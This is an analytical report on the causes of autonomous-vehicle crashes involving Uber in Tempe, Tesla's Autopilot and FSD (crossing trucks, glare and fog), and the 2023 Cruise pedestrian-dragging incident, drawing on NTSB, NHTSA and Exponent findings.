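The car did not have to stop completely to avoid Herzberg. The Volvo came with a driver assistance system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system switched on. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.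 In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies beyond the car's braking limits. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

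The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the operation of the ADS. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, and it grows as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

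Investigators traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in the field. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Their few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, so Uber had reason to know that operators were getting distracted.

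Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls it inexplicable that the NTSB described how routine trips inevitably wear down a driver's vigilance and then named the driver as the probable cause. He has a point, since the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and Uber's emergency plan relied on a person doing that. Vasquez still broke a clear rule, and the crash would probably not have happened if she had been watching the road. But her distraction doesn't explain why the software made an error that she needed to correct.

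The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### A missing idea or a few coding choices

The evidence rules out a sensing limit. Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, and the system recorded no sensor failures. Investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than in the car's forward-camera video. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. The video makes the crash look much harder to avoid, because she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

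Rarity doesn't explain the crash either. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to Waymo, wrote in 4brad's *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* that a pedestrian walking a bicycle "is not an obscure thing" and that Uber should have encountered it very often in testing. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, said that more than 70% of American pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. Uber had left a common situation out of its software, so the crash doesn't fit the narrower meaning of an edge case.

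The remaining possible explanations are gaps in rules and missing understanding. Fink reads the NTSB's documents as evidence that self-driving technology can't understand and anticipate how people behave. Cummings, in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, likewise blames the failures of such systems partly on a "fundamental lack of contextual reasoning".

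A driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a car or a bicycle still knows that it is the same object as a moment ago and that it is moving into the lane. Uber's system had the data to draw both conclusions but drew neither. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (2019) proposes building such knowledge into driving systems. It combines object detection with a program that reasons about space and time, so that the system can keep track of a cyclist who disappears from view and then reappears. Nothing was hiding Herzberg, so her case should have been easier.

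However, Uber had designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed, rather than training a network that failed to learn how objects persist. The missing crossing goal, the braking limits and the delay were also design choices. Engineers could find and change each of these without giving the car any general understanding of the world.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to be able to treat pedestrians as intending to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the braking force build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

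Uber then ran the data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and begun braking with more than 4 seconds left. The result supports the coding explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a crash its engineers already knew in detail. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which change made the difference.

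Adding a crossing goal might have done nothing by itself, because it applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. Keeping the history should have helped more, though perhaps not enough. According to the crash record, the software had a little history at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and it still predicted that Herzberg would follow the lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle than to her sideways movement.

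Keeping an object's history is also the broader repair. It helps with anything the software struggles to label, including things its designers never considered, such as two people carrying a sofa, whereas a crossing goal helps only with pedestrians. This ordinary design change therefore supplies some of the general knowledge that critics say is missing.

On this evidence, rule gaps explain the crash better than missing understanding does. The software did fail to treat an object as the same object when its label changed, but this came from a specific design choice that engineers knew how to correct. This conclusion would be weaker if the repaired software had later lost track of people in other ways. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes how a Cruise robotaxi lost track of a person after hitting her in 2023, but a different company had built that system.

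Uber's later testing was too limited to settle the matter. When the company returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department. When the NTSB published its report, Uber's cars were still driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Uber sold the self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020.

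## Tesla: crossing trucks, glare and fog

Uber's test car had lidar and radar, and both detected Elaine Herzberg in good time. Tesla's cars have no lidar, and in mid-2021 the company began to drop radar too, so if sensing limits cause serious crashes, Tesla's record is a good place to look for examples. The evidence comes from two fatal collisions with crossing trucks, when Teslas still had radar, and from later crashes in sun glare, fog and dust.

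### Two trucks, three years apart

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car ran under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The NTSB found that neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are separate from Autopilot, did not react either.

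Tesla said soon after the crash that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The car's records contain no sign that the system identified the truck. If the camera image had no usable contrast, the crash was a sensing failure, but nobody can check because none of the images investigators recovered showed the crash. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem.

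The second crash left better evidence. Shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died in the same way. The truck had pulled out of a farm driveway and was crossing the highway at about 11 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Video from the Tesla's forward camera shows the truck, but Tesla told investigators that its vision software had not consistently detected or tracked it, and that the camera's detections never matched the radar data.

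That mismatch mattered because the emergency braking needed both sensors to agree. Tesla also said that it had designed the braking for rear-end collisions, not for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

Radar has trouble identifying a crossing truck as a hazard because it measures speed only along the line of sight. The Tesla was doing 69 mph and the trailer was moving sideways, so the radar would have measured a closing speed of about 69 mph, the same as for a bridge or a road sign. Engineers often program software to discount such echoes so that cars don't brake at every bridge. After the Williston crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's radar tuned out anything resembling an overhead sign.

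About four seconds before the Delray Beach crash, another car passed in front of the truck, and the truck started to cross only after that. At 69 mph, or 31 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 68 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds. The software therefore had less than two seconds to recognise the truck to stop the car in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck early enough to take evasive action.

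Delray Beach is therefore a weaker example of a sensing limit than it first appears. The camera recorded the truck, but the software did not use the image reliably. The situation was not rare either. About 25,500 vehicles a day used the road, 6.4% of them heavy trucks, and security staff estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left the farm daily. Tesla had not designed its system to handle crossing trucks.

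### Drivers who trusted the system on the wrong roads

The NTSB gave nearly the same probable cause for both crashes: the truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. In the Williston car, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which led to a chime.

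After that crash, Tesla made Autopilot warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel. The change could not have helped at Delray Beach, because the driver switched on Autopilot's steering only 9.9 seconds before impact. At his speed, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds with no hands on the wheel.

Both drivers were also using Autopilot outside its ODD. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The road at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The software didn't enforce this restriction. At Williston, it classified the road as "preferred" and would have let the driver set speeds up to 90 mph.

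After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that automakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla never officially responded. In a separate investigation, it told the NTSB that such limits don't apply to driver assistance "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that automakers had such safeguards.

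NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) had closed the agency's own investigation of Williston after about seven months, without a recall.

A rule against using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have kept it off at both crash sites. Tesla could have added one, because its software already used the type of road to limit Autopilot's speed. The clearest explanation for these crashes is therefore a gap in the rules, combined with a perception system that Tesla had not built to detect crossing vehicles. The drivers might still have crashed without Autopilot, but they would have had more reason to watch the road.

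### How a camera loses its view

Fog and glare are harder on the sensors themselves. Fog droplets scatter light out of its path and add a grey veil of light from elsewhere. As a result, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres and β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03, and a car 50 metres ahead has only 22% of its close-up contrast. Software can amplify the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the image noise.

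Glare from a low sun gives many of a camera's pixels more light than they can record, leaving a white patch with no detail. A shorter exposure makes the patch smaller but darkens the rest of the scene. Sunlight also scatters off dirt on the glass and washes out other parts of the image.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and works better in low sun than cameras do. It works poorly in fog because its pulses cross the fog twice. In the same fog, an echo from 50 metres away is only about 5% as strong as in clear air. Dust can also produce echoes, which software may mistake for solid objects.

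Radar works in fog because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a droplet, and pass through with little loss. But it gives a much coarser picture than a camera. It can't detect lane markings or the colour of traffic lights, and it may not distinguish a stopped car from the bridge above it. A car with radar still couldn't drive normally in thick fog, but it would have a better chance of braking for the vehicle in front.

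### The investigation of low-visibility crashes

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It does more than Autopilot, steering through city streets and making turns. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

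By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis. This is the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

The alleged defect had also become more specific. In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on the "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began to drop radar.

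In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects there are others, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently.

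Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA has doubts about the updated version too, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Detecting a poor view is difficult partly because clear conditions are much more common. Suppose the cameras' view is dangerously poor for one minute in every thousand, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones. Over 10,000 minutes, it would give about 10 correct warnings and 100 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous minutes.

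Tesla may have faced this trade-off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company dated 2 July, says that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and also asked about any changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether they had made the software miss more real hazards.

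On the same day, the agency closed an investigation into the opposite error, unexpected braking, in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of the 24 answers, including those on the individual crashes and on false braking. The case was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

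### One kind of sensor or several

Musk's main argument for using cameras alone is that sensors can contradict each other. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese column labelled as AI-generated, summarises his view that these conflicts confuse the software and create more risk than relying on one kind of sensor. The column also says that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some cars but dropped it because it added more noise than useful information.

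Simple arithmetic supports Musk's point. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and their errors are independent.

| When the car brakes | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects a hazard | 10% | 1% |
| Both sensors detect it | 19% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor detects it | 1% | 2% |

If the camera and radar must both detect a hazard before the car brakes, as in the Delray Beach car's emergency braking system, adding radar nearly doubles the number of missed hazards. If detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses far fewer hazards but brakes unnecessarily twice as often. The effect of adding radar depends on how engineers combine the sensors, so a badly designed combination is weak evidence against radar itself.

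A better system would weight each sensor according to the conditions. In clear daylight it would rely on the camera to tell a bridge from a truck, and in fog it would give more weight to the radar. To do this, it has to detect when the camera's view is poor, which NHTSA says Tesla's software failed to do. A car with only cameras also needs to detect this, but it has no other type of sensor to rely on. Adding cameras helps less than adding radar, because fog affects all the cameras.

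Tesla has tried to improve the cameras' performance instead. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla claims this eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Software that works from raw sensor readings may well preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from a pixel that was already saturated, and fog still limits what the cameras can see.

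Some people at Tesla may also have had doubts. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone proves little. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, says that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk later wrote privately that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no radar then available was good enough.

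Radar would give a Tesla more information in fog, but the software would still have to use it well. The Uber crash showed that extra sensors aren't enough on their own.

### A driver who cannot see slows down

A careful driver in fog may not be able to see a stopped car 80 metres ahead either, but can see that the road fades into grey and slows down. A sensing limit therefore doesn't fully explain why a car hits something at speed.

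Take the fog with 100 metres of visibility again, and suppose the software can detect a stopped car only once it has at least a fifth of its normal contrast. It will then detect the car at about 54 metres. If the Tesla takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², this is what happens:

- At 65 mph it needs about 75 metres to stop, so it hits the car at roughly 38 mph.
- At 50 mph it needs about 47 metres, so it stops in time.

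The cameras and the fog are the same in both cases, and only the chosen speed differs. Under the counterfactual test, either better sensors or a lower speed would have prevented the crash. Choosing the lower speed requires the software to estimate how far the cameras can see.

That estimate is different from a list of detected objects, which may be empty because the road is clear or because the cameras can't see it. A human driver can tell which is the case, but a system that can't will treat fog as open road. If the images showed that the view was poor, the car had the information it needed to slow down, and the failure fits the definition of missing understanding. An engineer could also call it a rule gap. Driving instructors already teach people to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and a programmer could write the same rule for a car that can estimate that distance.

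Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes gives this view some support. If a software update might have changed the outcome in three of them, the cameras may have provided enough information in those cases for the car to respond better. But "may have affected" is a weak claim, and it covers only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also seems to treat speed as part of the problem. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, changed how the cars control their speed in bad weather.

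Slowing down doesn't always help. A car that comes over a hill into low sun, or meets a sudden cloud of dust, may have no time to react. Glare can also hide a pedestrian in one small part of an otherwise sharp image, and the software may not detect the problem. People make these mistakes too, and many drive too fast in fog. For each crash, investigators would need to know how long the view had been poor before impact. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the alerts, speeds and video from each crash, which could help investigators work this out.

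The drivers supervising FSD also failed to prevent these crashes, although they could presumably see the fog or glare. NHTSA thinks they may not have known that the conditions were affecting FSD, or that they needed to step in. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to justify several public statements, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's claim that it can drive in a whiteout. A driver who believed these claims would have had little reason to take over in fog.

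On present evidence, sensing limits probably contributed to many of the nine crashes, and they explain more here than in the Tempe or Delray Beach crashes. But the defect NHTSA alleges is that the software didn't detect when the cameras had reached those limits. Radar might have prevented some of the nine crashes, and so might slowing the camera-only cars when their view got worse.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the missing data

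Tesla's newest robotaxis, called Cybercabs, have no driver for the software to warn when it can't see. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), they have no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026.

Public filings on Tesla's robotaxis don't yet show how well they drive in fog or glare. NHTSA wrote to Tesla about its Austin service in July 2025, but Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers confidential, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed near schools. The petitioner supplied three videos and reported no crashes. If the allegation is true, a missed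 sign or a faulty rule is a likelier cause than poor visibility, which nothing in the filing suggests.

Redaction also makes it hard to find the cause of crashes in Teslas with drivers. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that driver assistance was on but redacted other data. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found the same problem in the federal records of three more deaths. Outsiders who know only that the system was on can't tell whether the cameras missed something, the software misread it or the driver overrode the car.

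In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, US senators point out that a severe crash can destroy a Tesla's data connection, so the company's automatic reporting system receives nothing. They say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

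## Cruise 2023: a pedestrian dragged after a collision

Cruise released much more information about its worst crash than Tesla has about any of its crashes. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

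Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both analyses in a filing with California's utilities commission, with many technical passages blacked out. Exponent relied on Cruise for its data, and Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as Smith (2024) points out.

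California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but criticised its staff for playing them a video over poor internet connections without pointing out the dragging.

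### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi and the Nissan waited side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. The robotaxi's lidar detected the woman 38 seconds before the car hit her, and its software correctly labelled her a pedestrian. After the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection. The woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and crossed from right to left.

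The table combines Exponent's timings with those in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman's reconstruction. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track | About 17.6 |
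| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rising to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

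The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would clear it in time. She did, but oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. By then the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not act on this because it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

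### How the software lost track of her

The software tracked the woman as a single object until the Nissan hit her. She then spent 1.7 seconds on the Nissan, first on its bonnet and then tumbling over its roof. The software began to detect her only intermittently, and it stopped tracking her 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her.

The unredacted text doesn't explain why detection failed. Tracking software typically predicts where an object will be in the next frame, looks for a match nearby, and stops looking after several misses. *The Exponent Report on the Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the software may have been waiting for a match for much of the 0.9 seconds. A person rolling over a car roof doesn't look or move like someone walking. The woman had been moving at 2.6 mph before the Nissan carried her along at up to about 20 mph.

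The software still labelled her correctly at times, the last time 0.3 seconds before impact. But when she landed face down in the robotaxi's lane, the software could not track her accurately and braked because it had detected "occupied space" ahead. Cruise had sensibly programmed it to treat anything unidentified as a possible person. It did not give the command to brake until about half a second after she landed, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

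### A side impact and a pull-over

After a crash, Cruise's software chose a response according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Exponent traced the dragging to this sequence:

1. The collision software used the object's tracked position just before impact to work out which part of the car had hit it.
2. The lidars supplying that position could barely detect the woman, because the robotaxi itself blocked their view. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane.
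3. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.
4. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software treated the side impact as less severe, and this triggered an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road.
5. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software therefore rejected the place where it had stopped and drove on.

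The car would have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct. Whether the woman was labelled a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision software responded to unidentified objects as it did to people. Cruise's collision software went wrong because of the woman's position, unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which had discarded an object's history when its label changed.

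The robotaxi also requested remote assistance, but it moved off without waiting for an answer, after being stationary for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already pulling over.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under the car. He cites the camera view against the argument that only a sensor under the car could have prevented the dragging.

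About two seconds after the robotaxi moved off, her body's resistance made a wheel spin. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from that of the other wheels. The software detected this effect of her body but treated it as a fault in the car, and put the car into a "degraded state", a category Cruise had created for malfunctions. This stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

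### Whether a human would have hit her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the robotaxi's initial impact with the pedestrian. It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but the robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

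If Exponent reached its conclusion by adding those times, its reasoning is too simple, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the recorded speeds, the robotaxi travelled about 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have covered about 16 metres before braking and another 5 while braking, stopping about 2 metres short of the pedestrian. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would still have hit her, though at a lower speed. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have noticed the Nissan hit her and others would not. Its conclusion is therefore reasonable for a typical driver but not for a quick one.

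Once the pedestrian was lying in the lane, no human could have reacted in time. Exponent calculated that a computer could have avoided her only by triggering the brakes the moment she landed.

Koopman objects that this begins the analysis too late. California law tells drivers to slow down, or take other necessary action, when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the robotaxi accelerated. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, she would have landed about 13 metres ahead of it. Even with the same half-second delay, and braking only as hard as it did after hitting her, it would have stopped about 5 metres short of her. This calculation does not assume superhuman reactions or any prediction of where the Nissan would throw her.

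Koopman also thinks Exponent applied inconsistent standards. It accepted the robotaxi's acceleration towards a pedestrian as suitable for a machine that makes precise predictions, but excused the car's slow response by comparing it with a human's. Exponent was stricter about the dragging, finding that an alert driver would have known about the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

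### Knowing that someone is still there

Koopman writes that the software "essentially forgot" it had hit a pedestrian. People rarely make this mistake because they have object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. People develop it as babies, and drivers use it whenever a cyclist disappears behind a lorry.

Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, give a version for driving software. Let o(t) be 1 if the sensors can detect a road user at time t and 0 if they can't, and let r(t) be the software's record of that road user. Object permanence then requires:

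if o(t) = 0, and o(t′) = 1 at some earlier time t′, then r(t) must exist

Many research models fail this test, partly because of how researchers train them. About 30% of the road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, are out of the sensors' view at any moment. Developers usually delete hidden road users from the training labels, and the standard scoring counts a prediction of one as a false alarm. Both practices favor models that stop tracking road users once they are hidden.

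Papais and colleagues filled in the missing labels by estimating where each hidden road user had been, then tested several versions of an end-to-end model called SparseDrive. The score for detecting road users runs from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score for hidden road users |
|---|---|
| Original model, standard labels | 0 |
| Added memory component, standard labels | 0 |
| Original model, new labels | 0.021 |
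| Added memory component, new labels | 0.126 |
| Full redesign, new labels | 0.249 |

The memory component was useless until the training labels rewarded its use. The full redesign also roughly halved the collision rate of planned paths in 600 difficult samples, although the test compared plans with recordings and did not involve driving a car. It thus seems that engineers can partly build in object permanence with suitable labels and design, but it is still far from reliable. The redesigned model scored 0.421 for visible road users, and another system, *iSEE* (2026), sometimes freezes its estimate of a hidden object's position while the object moves, or moves the estimate while the object stays still.

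These experiments don't show how Cruise's tracker worked. They also assume that hidden road users move fairly smoothly, but the woman did not. If the robotaxi's software had kept her record and moved her estimated position along at her walking pace, it would have placed her near the crosswalk, but the Nissan had carried her about 15 metres down the road. To find her, the software would also have needed to predict how the collision would move her.

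After it had stopped, the robotaxi needed much less information to justify staying still. It would have been enough to have a record that a pedestrian had been nearby, that the car had just hit something and that nobody had located her since.

### A missing inference or a wrong rule

The case for missing understanding is stronger here than in Tempe. The software predicted paths that could collide but did not treat the possible collision as a danger, and it accelerated after the Nissan had hit the pedestrian. It did not recognise her legs in the camera image, and it classified the drag of her body as a mechanical fault. A driver who understood that people can be knocked into other lanes or trapped under cars would have had several chances to avoid the worst of the harm. The robotaxi had relevant sensor data each time but took none of these chances.

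Those failures are not entirely separate evidence, since they may share one gap. Cruise's software apparently could not represent a collision between two other road users, or a person underneath the car. Engineers could add both abilities without giving the software any broader understanding of the physical world.

After the impact, the collision software had a record of hitting something, and its rules treated that thing as a possible person, so "forgot" is also slightly misleading here. The record gave the wrong location for the pedestrian, but pulling over at once would have been dangerous even if the location had been right, because someone hit by the side of a car can also fall under its wheels.

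Cruise could therefore have prevented the dragging with a simple rule that the car must stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human has checked. The software already had the information it needed to apply this rule. Koopman recommends waiting for remote staff in this way, and thinks Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over quickly because the public was angry about robotaxis blocking traffic. Exponent's public text explains the pull-over only as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition". If Koopman is right, Cruise left a gap in the car's rules by ranking clearing the lane above checking for an injured person.

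Sensing limits contributed, because the robotaxi's own body hid the woman from the lidars at the crucial moment. Better coverage close to the car might have allowed the system to correctly label the collision as a frontal impact. But the camera recorded her legs, and the waiting rule would have worked without an accurate position.

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case", and staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The sequence of events was rare, but Koopman argues that anyone could have foreseen a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane. The waiting rule applies to every collision with a pedestrian, however the person came to be in the road, so it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing this sequence.

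A rule gap is therefore the best explanation for the dragging. Missing understanding better explains the first impact, because the software had the information it needed to recognise a dangerous situation in the next lane but kept accelerating. Still, a rule to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks might have prevented that impact.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covered the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said a defect could make a car pull over instead of staying still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The remedy was a software update, and Cruise said that with it the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October.

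Cruise had a remedy within a month that changed only the collision software, which supports the view that the dragging came from a narrow, correctable fault. But it is unclear from the filing whether engineers improved how the software locates an impact, changed the rule about when to pull over, or did both. Locating the impact better would help when someone is hit from the front, and a new rule could also protect a person trapped at the side. The official version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, lists the cause only as "NR", the usual abbreviation for "not reported".

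The recall report also leaves out the mislabelled map, the acceleration towards the crosswalk and the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. It says the robotaxi "braked aggressively but still made contact", although almost all the braking came after contact.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so Cruise might not have discovered the problem through ordinary driving for years. The same defect would cause an expected 2 to 20 such collisions over 200 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet has driven.

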